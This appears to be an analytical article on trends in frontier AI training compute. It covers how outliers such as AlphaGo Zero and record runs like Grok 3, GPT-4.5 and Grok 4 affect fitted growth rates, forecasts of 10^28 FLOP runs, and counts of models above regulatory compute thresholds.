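Epoch AI found that the choice of curve can also matter for language models, where there are no famous outliers like the Go systems. For the ten largest language models at any time since June 2017, the kinked fit gives growth of 5.0x a year after mid-2020 and the discontinuous fit gives 6.7x. The discontinuous fit has the lower BIC by only 0.6 points, but the article's headline uses the kinked figure.

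Epoch AI warned that the growth rates and the date of the slowdown are not robust. It recommended a range of 4–5x a year, which includes the central estimates from every fit with a break except the kinked fit that includes the two Go systems. It later revised its compute estimates for the two systems to below GNMT's, which would make the difference between including and excluding them much smaller.

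### How the definition of the frontier changes the growth rate

Changing the definition of a frontier model changes estimated long-run growth more than removing the Go systems does. Epoch AI's 2024 data show growth of 3.7x a year since 2010 (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x) under the 2022 rule, which compared each run with others of its time, and 5.3x a year under the top-ten rule.

The number of models in the running top list matters much less. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from 5 to 20 and got growth rates between 5.15x and 5.44x. Cottier and colleagues ran a similar test on training costs and found similar growth for the top 3, 5, 10 and 20.

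These tests don't settle whether a running list of the largest models measures the same thing throughout the period, because the number of models in the database has grown. Epoch AI's current table has 18 models from 2010 to 2012. If the ranking starts in 2010, all 18 were among the ten largest when they appeared, because the first ten qualified automatically and the next eight replaced very small runs. From 2015 to 2017, leaving out the two Go systems, 17 of 44 models qualified. In 2021, 16 of 62 did.

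The top-ten rule therefore starts with almost every notable model and later selects only the larger ones, so its fitted trend is steeper than the growth among models at a fixed rank in the field. The 2022 rule compares each run with the average for its time, so its threshold rises roughly as fast as the whole field. This is probably why the 2022 rule gives a rate close to the 4.1x a year that Epoch AI found for all notable models.

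The choice between 5.3x and 3.7x therefore depends partly on the question being asked. The top-ten rule is better for tracking the largest training runs, including any effect of more developers competing to build them. The 2022 rule is closer to tracking projects that are large for their time. Cottier and colleagues found a related effect on costs when they selected models by distance from the compute trend, which excluded many earlier models and produced a flatter cost trend.

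Epoch AI has since narrowed the headline measure on its dashboard to the five largest language models from 2020 onward. It estimates growth of 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Because the series starts in 2020 and contains only language models, it excludes the Go systems without listing them as exceptions.

### How well the slowdown holds up

A single line fitted to the data since 2010 gives growth of a little over 5x a year. This result holds without the two Go systems and at any cut-off from 5 to 20, but not under the 2022 rule. Growth since about 2018 is less certain, but it is 4.2x to 4.8x a year in every fit except the kinked one that includes the Go systems.

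A separate analysis by Epoch AI supports the lower end of that range. It fitted a single line to frontier models from 2018 onwards and found growth of 4.17x a year. The middle 80% of bootstrap estimates fell between 3.74x and 4.62x. Starting in 2017 or 2019, or using the top 5 or top 15 models, gave similar results.

The slowdown itself passes Epoch AI's main test even without the two Go systems. Both fits with a break have a BIC about 20 points lower than the straight line's, and a lower BIC in every bootstrap sample. A 20-point difference is far beyond strong evidence on Lohn's scale. The Go systems did not create the slowdown in this sample, although including them roughly doubles the BIC evidence for it.

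Cross-validation gives a much weaker result. With the Go systems included, adding a break to the straight-line fit reduces the error on held-out models from 0.74 to 0.63 or 0.60. Without them, the kinked fit reduces the error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the discontinuous fit raises it slightly, to 0.54. The intervals overlap almost completely.

The size of this gap is easier to judge from the published test statistics, from which the number of models and the penalties Epoch AI used can be calculated. The calculation gives 91 frontier models with the Go systems and 96 without them, because removing the two systems let seven other models into the top ten. For all notable models, the same calculation gives 333, which matches the number Epoch AI reports. In the sample of 96, the kink reduces the squared error by about 30% on the models used for the fit, but by only 4% on held-out models.

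Based on the same statistics, Epoch AI appears to have penalised the kinked fit for three extra parameters and the discontinuous fit for four, one more than each seems to need. This makes its BIC test slightly too strict about accepting a slowdown. It does not affect the choice between the two fits, because they still differ by one parameter.

Epoch AI's two tests also disagreed about Google DeepMind's largest models. The discontinuous fit had a BIC 34 points lower than the simple exponential's, but cross-validation did not support it, so Epoch AI kept the exponential. The same standard would rule out the discontinuous fit for all frontier models excluding the Go systems, leaving only a slight preference for the kinked fit.

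The robustness check on the size of the top list also seems to include the Go systems. At a cut-off of 10, its BIC difference is −39.6, close to the results with them and about twice those without. The check shows that the slowdown does not depend on choosing ten models rather than five or twenty, but it probably does not show that this holds when the outliers are removed.

The wider sample of all notable models shows no clear slowdown. Neither fit with a break has a lower BIC than a straight line, and estimated growth is faster after the break. Lohn had allowed for this possibility, writing that compute for all models might be growing more smoothly than compute for the largest ones.

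The top-ten rule became stricter over time, which may explain part of the difference. It admitted every model at first but fewer than two in five by 2015 to 2017, so it exaggerates growth in the early years. As the share of qualifying models falls more slowly, measured growth should slow even if the underlying pace stays the same. Nobody appears to have estimated how much of the slowdown this accounts for. The effect would be present whether or not the Go systems are included.

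A moderate slowdown among the largest runs is still more likely than not, because BIC consistently supports it and Lohn found one with a different selection rule. His result is not fully independent, since he used the same database and his sample was more sensitive to the Go systems. The evidence for a sharp change in 2018, or for any particular size of slowdown, is much weaker.

### Possible causes

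Lohn and Epoch AI explain the slowdown differently. Lohn emphasises cost and diminishing returns. Using OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 and an assumed training cost of $100 million, he estimated that a $10 million model would solve a set of programming problems about 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74%, and a trillion-dollar model only about 91%. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* similarly attributes slower growth to the expense of training and running larger models.

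This argument fits 2023 better than 2018. The estimates concern models that cost tens of millions of dollars, while Lohn estimated that GPT-3, released two years after the supposed break, cost single-digit millions. Cottier and colleagues also found that the cost of training frontier models rose by 2.4x a year from 2016 to the end of 2023. They did not test whether the growth rate changed during that period, but developers were clearly still willing to increase their budgets.

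Epoch AI suggested that researchers in the early 2010s were using much less compute than they could have. Once they saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly on small clusters of GPUs. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. The timing is plausible. Excluding the Go systems, the largest run in Epoch AI's current table by the end of 2017 had used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the first to pass 10^22 came in September 2019.

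The growth that followed also came partly from larger clusters. In Epoch AI's breakdown of frontier training since 2018, the number of chips per run grew by 1.7x a year, the length of runs by 1.5x and the speed of each chip by 1.4x. If this explanation is right, a comparable breakdown for 2010 to 2017 should show chip numbers growing faster in those years. Epoch AI said it was not confident in the explanation and did not have enough information to determine the cause.

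## The record runs of 2025: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

Epoch AI's current trend for frontier language models starts in 2020, so AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero cannot distort it, but it has other very large runs at the end. For 14 months after December 2023, no run in Epoch AI's table exceeded Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, at about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and ten days later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, at about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 raised the record to about 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP in July. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

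### Where the estimates come from

These totals, like those for the Go systems, are third-party estimates. Epoch AI included Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in a mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP and has since revised its estimates for both.

| Model | Mid-2025 figure (FLOP) | Current figure (FLOP) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | "Low-precision" |
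| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | "High-precision" |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | "Low-precision" |
| Grok 4 | – | 5.0 × 10^26 | "Significant uncertainty" |

The first three labels belong to the mid-2025 figures, and Epoch AI attached no numerical margin to them.

Of the three compute estimates, the one for Grok 3 has the best evidence. Epoch AI based it on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Musk says in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took ten times as much compute as for Grok 2. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make Grok 3 about 3 × 10^26. xAI's cluster had about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so three months of training at 40% of peak speed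 comes to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Both calculations support the current figure over the older one.

Epoch AI based its older estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute on the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute it knew. It then found the compute on each curve that matched GPT-4.5's score and took the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

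This method can miss outliers. If a developer uses an unusually large amount of compute but gets only an ordinary gain in performance, an estimate based on benchmarks will be too low and too close to the trend. That may have happened with GPT-4.5, whose training run was estimated in mid-2025 to be only 1.3 times as large as Gemini 1.0 Ultra's and is now estimated to be 4.2 times as large.

The higher figure fits what is known about the hardware. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the GPT-4.5 cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, and wrote that it had more evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would need two to five months to perform 2.1 × 10^26 operations. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the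 training over several clusters. The current figure is exactly ten times the estimate for GPT-4. If Epoch AI calculated it that way, it is at least as uncertain as the GPT-4 estimate, which is based on secondhand reports.

Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It warned that xAI's public statements "are often vague". AlphaGo Master's compute was likewise a guess scaled from AlphaGo Zero's, so the estimates in each pair of high points on the chart share much of their error.

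### How the jump compares with AlphaGo Master's

On the older figures, AlphaGo Master used 30 times as much compute as GNMT, the previous record holder, while Grok 3 used 7 times as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If Master dates from January 2017, it came little more than three months after GNMT, and growth of 5x a year would have raised the record by a factor of about 1.5 in that time. Grok 3 came more than 14 months after Gemini, and the same growth would have raised the record by a factor of 6.9. Grok 3 therefore almost exactly matched steady growth, while Master was about 19 times larger than steady growth would have produced, or about 5 times larger if it dates from October 2017.

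Grok 3 looks ordinary next to earlier records but large next to other models of its time. During 2024 several developers trained models of 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and none used more compute than Gemini. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. At 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it is the largest model in the table from any developer other than xAI, OpenAI and Google, and Grok 3 used nearly 7 times as much compute.

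There is also a stronger case for including the 2025 runs in the trend than the Go systems. They produced language models, like nearly all current frontier models, and their developers could sell access to them. Epoch AI's 2024 argument that the Go systems were unrepresentative of modern machine learning does not apply to these runs. But xAI trained two of the three models and OpenAI the other, so they are weak evidence of what developers in general were doing.

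### The effect on current growth rates

Epoch AI's published growth rates have hardly changed since the new records. It still gives 5x a year for the five largest language models. For all notable models, it gives 4.4x (headline) or 4.7x (regression table), compared with the 4–5x it recommended in 2024.

The table of notable models has enough data to estimate how much the three runs affect the growth rate for language models. It includes 42 language models since 2020 that ranked among the five largest at release, counting those that also handle images. A straight line fitted to them gives growth of 4.8x a year, close to the published 5x.

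| Models in the fit | Number | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the top five at release | 42 | 4.8x a year | 5.3 months |
| Without Grok 3 | 42 | 4.5x a year | 5.5 months |
| Without Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 | 40 | 4.3x a year | 5.7 months |

(Removing Grok 3 lets Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the top five, which is why the number in the second row does not fall.)

The three runs raise the estimated growth by about 0.5x a year. Grok 3 is about 5 times above the trend line fitted without them, Grok 4 about 4 times and GPT-4.5 about 3 times. AlphaGo Zero was 31 times above the comparable line for OpenAI's 2018 chart. Restoring the mid-2025 figures for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which were later revised, has a smaller effect, lowering the growth rate only from 4.8x to 4.7x.

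The sample of all notable models contains more than 400 models besides these three. A rough calculation from the dates and fitted slope suggests that removing the three runs would lower the 4.7x regression estimate by less than 0.1x. The unexplained gap between that estimate and the 4.4x headline figure is several times larger.

Grok 3 has also come up as a possible outlier in research on algorithmic progress. One analysis estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. It grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a composite benchmark, selected those that reached each level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell 57-fold a year on a weighted average across levels, and the median was 16-fold. A critic suspected that these rates came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which had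 used a great deal of compute for their level of ability.

The suspicion was reasonable, because Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a week later with about a tenth of the compute. Training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. The analyst had left out one model at a time and rebuilt the list of most efficient models after each removal. Without Grok 3, the estimated reduction in the compute needed to reach that score falls from about 30,000-fold a year to about 3,300-fold, though neither number is believable as a lasting rate.

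The overall result held up much better. Leaving out both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but still thought the drop in the average was significant for two data points and preferred the median.

Grok 4 distorted the results more when the analyst included models with less certain compute estimates. At one level, it was the first of three models spanning only two months, and the fitted line implied that the compute needed to reach that level fell about 10^16-fold a year. The analyst had given that level no weight. Because this check was about efficiency, it cannot show how Grok 3 affects the growth of compute. Unlike a compute trend, the efficiency estimate averaged over a dozen separate lines, which limited the effect of any bad one.

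### Counting reinforcement learning

Language models now go through a second training stage, post-training, which increasingly relies on reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, an automatic check or another model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. As with AlphaGo Zero, generating the attempts takes a large part of the computation.

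In an article co-written with people from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI states that its totals add pre-training and post-training compute without weighting and exclude synthetic data generation. For example, the table lists DeepSeek-V3, a base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1, which adds reinforcement learning to that base, at 4.0 × 10^24. The difference is 18% of the base model's total, which is consistent with the article's statement that reinforcement learning for a version of R1 took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

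The compute total seems to include the attempts that the model generates during training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) includes post-training in a final run and assumes that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because it is "inference-heavy", meaning that the model spends much of the time producing text. That adjustment makes sense only if the operations counted include those used to produce the text. If so, Epoch AI's table treats very similar kinds of work differently, because it counts the attempts a language model generates during training but leaves out the games AlphaGo Zero played during training.

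For Grok 4 the choice makes some difference. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3. xAI's launch presentation also seemed to show the same amount of pre-training for both models. If P is that pre-training and R is Grok 3's reinforcement learning, the current totals imply

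P + R = 3.5 × 10^26 and P + 10R = 5.0 × 10^26

This gives R = 1.7 × 10^25 and P = 3.3 × 10^26. Reinforcement learning would then account for 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4's total, or one third. Leaving it out would cut the total by a factor of 1.5, compared with nearly 500 for AlphaGo Zero's self-play, and would hardly change the top-five growth rate.

The larger doubt is how many operations xAI's chips performed. At full 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would amount to

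246 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Grok 4's listed total is 57% of what the chips could have done at peak speed, while Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles peak speed and would lower the share to a plausible 29%. But reinforcement learning usually reaches a much smaller share of peak. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. If half the chip-hours went to pre-training at 40% of peak and half to reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 would not have broken Grok 3's record. Even then, the fitted growth would fall only from 4.8x to 4.7x a year.

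### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also use compute to generate training data. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text written by another model, and Epoch AI and its co-authors estimate that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. The EU's AI Act counts this compute as training compute, but Epoch AI's totals exclude it, so a model can exceed the Act's threshold even if Epoch AI's total for it is below that threshold.

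Distillation can make a much larger difference. A small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher", which lets it reach a given ability with less training of its own. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick this way, alongside its teacher, Behemoth. The table lists Maverick at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding Behemoth's 5.2 × 10^25 would make that total 25 times larger.

Several students can share one teacher, so adding the teacher's training compute to each student's total would count the same operations several times. For a trend in the largest runs, the teacher's own entry is enough, provided the developer announces the teacher. If a company uses the year's largest model only to teach smaller ones and never mentions it, the chart will omit that year's largest run. The usual count also excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score a language model's attempts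 during reinforcement learning, though this is a smaller problem.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had usually increased training compute about 100-fold from one numbered GPT generation to the next. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

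Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

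OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and presumably got something better than GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks it used less compute because it lacked time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and carefully built training problems, and both take longer with a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

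Others gave similar reasons for the general pause in very large pre-training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, says pre-training is on hold until the returns to reasoning level off. Josh You of Epoch AI adds that companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments to find the best training recipes.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, reinforcement learning would match pre-training in eight months at that pace, and further increases would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless shortages of good data or training problems prevented it. Epoch AI's table of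 notable models has no entry for GPT-6, so the prediction cannot yet be checked against it.

GPT-5 shows that a leading developer's newest model need not be among its largest. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs grew by about 5x a year. By then, a trend line fitted to the most capable models would have differed considerably from one fitted to the largest runs.

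### The missing runs of 2026

A November 2026 copy of the table of notable models ends in September 2025. Its last seven entries, all later than Grok 4, are five models from Chinese and South Korean developers and OpenAI's two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The largest of the seven by training compute is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3% of Grok 4's total. The table omits GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although the mid-2025 list had a speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4.

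Part of the reason is that the usual fallback, estimating compute from benchmark scores, no longer works. Epoch AI would not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because these models also improve their answers by using more compute when they respond. Better algorithms add further error, since a new model can match an older one's score with less training. When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, there is little left to base an estimate on.

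These gaps mainly affect the largest closed runs, which drop out of the sample, while open models stay in because their developers tend to publish the size of the network and the amount of data. A fit to all notable models would then show slower growth even if growth at the frontier had not slowed. A top-five list is more likely to stay unchanged, because the models that would enter it have no compute figures. Epoch AI's dashboard, last updated in November 2026, puts growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. At 5x a year, that takes 5.7 years, which leads to the autumn of 2025. The published rate may therefore describe growth up to Grok 4 and very little after it.

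The gaps also make forecasts hard to score. Epoch AI extrapolated from its data and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The current table lists three. Developers may have trained many more, but the projection covers only models that they announce and whose training compute outsiders can estimate.

No newer record has turned up since October 2026 either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, up to late November, covers chip sales, data centres and company spending. According to one piece from that month, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) likewise estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use, so no single run can appear as an outlier in it.

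Such totals cannot replace data on the missing runs, because the share spent on final training runs varies between developers. Denain and Wu found that these runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The share can also change quickly. OpenAI's projected research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its 2025 flagship model probably took less compute to train than the one before.

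## What each growth rate would have predicted

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI compared growth rates by checking how well each would have predicted later runs. It started from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. For each rate, it calculated how large the biggest run should have been when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and when Gemini 1.0 Ultra appeared in December 2023. Epoch AI called this a retrodiction because the later runs had already happened.

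Epoch AI published results for growth of 4x and 5x a year. It also reported the rates it would have found using only pre-GPT-3 data, which were 3.2x for all notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. The table applies those two rates in the same way.

| Growth a year | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 4x | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
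| 5x | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6.9x | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Estimated actual compute | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

The rates of 4x and 5x predict the actual runs well, but Epoch AI had found them in data that included GPT-4 and Gemini. A forecaster in May 2020 could have known only the other two rates, and their predictions for December 2023 differ by a factor of about 15. Epoch AI considered both predictions "reasonably consistent" with the actual runs. That description is generous to the frontier rate, which overshoots Gemini by a factor of more than 5.

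### Extending the test to Grok 4

The same arithmetic works for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, 5.1 years after GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that it used 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. At 4.2x a year, for example, the prediction is

3.1 × 10^23 × 4.2^5.115 = 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP

| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Prediction for July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | Large-scale trend, 2022 study | 2.2 × 10^25 | 23 times too low |
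| 3.3x | Kinked fit with both Go systems | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.6 times too low |
| 4.2x | Kinked fit without them | 4.8 × 10^26 | 4% too low |
| 5.3x | Single line since 2010 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3 times too high |
| 11.5x (doubling every 3.4 months) | OpenAI, 2018 | 8 × 10^28 | 170 times too high |

These predictions are simple extrapolations, not published forecasts. They clearly count against the rates at the top and bottom of the table. Even the upper end of the 2022 study's 95% interval, 3.0x a year, gives only 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

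With the kinked fit, leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero also seems to give a better prediction, since the 4.2x rate without them is almost exactly right and the 3.3x rate with them is well short. But Epoch AI's discontinuous fit gives 4.35x with the Go systems and 4.82x without them. Those rates predict 5.7 × 10^26 and 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so including the Go systems gives the closer prediction.

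### Why the match with Grok 4 is weak evidence

Epoch AI fitted both growth rates, 3.3x and 4.2x, to data that ran to May 2024. That data included GPT-3, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra and covered about four of the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4, so only the last 14 months can be used to test either rate.

Starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 removes most of the overlap. Over the 19 months to Grok 4, growth of 3.3x, 4.2x and 5.3x a year gives 3.3, 4.9 and 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The highest prediction is about twice the lowest, and the estimate for Grok 4 is not precise enough to show which is right. If xAI's reinforcement learning used its chips inefficiently, Grok 4's total could be as low as 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the 2022 study's 2.3x a year, which gives 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP from this starting point, would then be close.

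Which growth rate predicts better also depends on the date of the test. On 16 February 2025, the largest run in Epoch AI's table was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Starting from GPT-3, a rate of 3.3x predicted 8.7 × 10^25 for that day and 4.2x predicted 2.7 × 10^26, so the slower rate was clearly better. The next day, xAI released Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the faster rate became better. Because records rise in jumps, a smooth curve looks too high just before a jump and too low just after it.

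The choice of GPT-3 as the starting point matters too. Growth to Grok 4 averaged 4.2x a year from GPT-3, 4.7x from Google's chatbot Meena, released four months before GPT-3, and 5.5x from Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, released in October 2021. It averaged only 2.6x from AlphaGo Zero, using that model's older figure of 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. With the right starting run, one could probably support any rate between 2.6x and 5.5x.

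### Forecasts from the data available at the time

A fairer test of leaving out the Go systems is to fit the trend only to models released before the forecast. The table does this for two dates. Each fit is a single straight line through the frontier models in Epoch AI's current table and the older figures for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Each forecast starts from the run named in the third column.

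| Data up to | Go systems | Starting run | Fitted growth | Run to predict | Prediction (FLOP) | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | Included | AlphaGo Zero | 7.7x a year | GPT-3 | 7 × 10^25 | 230 times |
| End of 2017 | Left out | GNMT | 6.4x a year | GPT-3 | 6 × 10^24 | 19 times |
| May 2020 | Included | GPT-3 | 5.9x a year | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.1 times |
| May 2020 | Left out | GPT-3 | 5.5x a year | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.6 times |

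These are rough calculations, and no forecaster at the time had exactly this data. The fits for May 2020 also give slower growth than the 6.9x Epoch AI reported in 2024, probably because Epoch has since added models and revised its estimates.

Leaving out the Go systems makes the end-of-2017 forecast of GPT-3's training compute about 12 times smaller, mostly because the starting point changes. Extrapolating from GNMT at the faster rate of 7.7x a year gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the faster rate accounts for a factor of 2 and starting from AlphaGo Zero for a factor of 6. A forecaster who fitted the line without the Go systems but still started from the largest known run would have kept most of the error.

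For May 2020, the Go systems made little difference to the forecasts, since both were too high by about a factor of 3. Both were too high because growth in the largest runs had slowed, which neither straight line could show.

A third comparison uses the 2022 study's appendix on record-setting runs, which gave growth of about 2.7x a year with the Go systems and 3.0x without them. Starting from GPT-3, those rates predict 5 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP for July 2025. Grok 4 used 11 and 6 times those amounts. Here, including the Go systems made the forecast too low rather than too high.

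Leaving out the Go systems improved the forecast in all three cases, which is better evidence for excluding them than the close match between the 4.2x growth rate and Grok 4. But the improvement was large only for the forecast made just after AlphaGo Zero appeared, and the forecasts without the Go systems were still wrong by factors of 19, 2.6 and 6.

### When a run would reach 10^28 FLOP

A training run of 10^28 FLOP would use 20 times as much compute as Grok 4. If compute grows by a factor of g per year, it would reach that level ln 20 / ln g years after July 2025. The next table shows these dates alongside those extrapolated from GPT-3.

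| Growth a year | Starting from GPT-3 | Starting from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | November 2032 | February 2029 |
| 3.3x | February 2029 | January 2028 |
| 4.2x | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| 5.3x | August 2026 | April 2027 |
| 11.5x | August 2024 | September 2026 |

The choice between 3.3x and 4.2x growth moves the predicted date by about 18 months if the projection starts from GPT-3, and by five months if it starts from Grok 4. The five-month difference is the relevant one for a forecaster today, who would have no reason to ignore five years of known runs. The two rates from the discontinuous fit give dates less than two months apart.

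Uncertainty about Grok 4's training compute matters more than this. If Grok 4 used 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, training compute growing 4.2x a year would reach 10^28 FLOP in March 2028, seven months later than in the table.

Future spending could also matter more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecasts on how much developers spend on hardware, how much computing power each dollar buys and how long training runs last. In its aggressive scenario, where the hardware for the largest run in 2030 costs $1 trillion, the first run above 10^28 FLOP comes in 2027. It comes in 2028 in the median scenario, where that hardware costs $200 billion, and in 2029 in the conservative one, where it costs $30 billion.

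### What the growth rates would cost

In Epoch AI's median scenario, compute continues to grow 4.6x a year. Epoch AI assumes that computing power per dollar grows 1.3x a year and training time about 1.13x, so spending has to grow about 3.1x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found a similar rate, with training costs rising by about 0.5 orders of magnitude, or 3.2x, a year from 2009 to 2022.

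The scenario's dollar figures don't seem to match this. Spending on the largest cluster starts at about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, and reaching $200 billion five years later requires growth of only 2.3x a year. Combined with the other two factors, that gives

2.3 × 1.3 × 1.13 = 3.4x a year

The median scenario appears to assume average compute growth of about 3.4x, close to the 3.3x from the kinked fit that includes the Go systems. Epoch AI first set the 2030 figure at about $300 billion, but lowered it because training all the projected models would have needed too much electricity.

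Under the same assumptions, a fitted growth rate of 3.3x a year implies a cluster costing about $170 billion by the start of 2030, 4.2x implies about $570 billion, and 5.3x implies $1.8 trillion. Over a few years, the evidence favours a rate near 4.2x. Through 2030, a slower rate may be more accurate because of the cost and the power supply, whether or not AlphaGo Zero belongs in the data.

### Models above regulatory thresholds

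Growth rates also affect forecasts of how many models will exceed legal compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a US export framework issued at the end of the Biden administration, it projects 45 to 148, with a median of 81. These ranges are 90% intervals for released models, some of which would fall outside the laws for reasons other than compute, such as being available only in China.

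Kumar and Manning project the total compute used for AI, then assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They allocate a share of that training compute to the largest run and divide the rest among smaller models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023.

The total grows by a median of 4.1x a year, a weighted average of two estimates. One is 3.4x, from an analysis of chip supply and use, and the other is 6.3x, the growth in total training compute in Epoch AI's data from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning gave the first estimate three times the weight of the second and called this choice subjective.

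The historical estimate depends heavily on the Go systems because it uses yearly totals from 2017 onward. Adding up Epoch AI's current table by year and fitting a line to the logarithms of the totals gives growth of 6.0x a year, or 6.2x without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. If the two systems are given their older figures, they make up more than 99% of the 2017 total, and growth drops to 3.4x. The published estimate is 6.3x, so Kumar and Manning probably used data in which the two systems had low figures or were missing.

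Adding up the runs before taking logarithms lets a single run determine a whole year's total. With the older Go figures, the weighted average would have been 3.4x a year instead of 4.1x. After five years at the lower rate, total compute would be about 2.5 times smaller, and reaching the same level would take about nine months longer.

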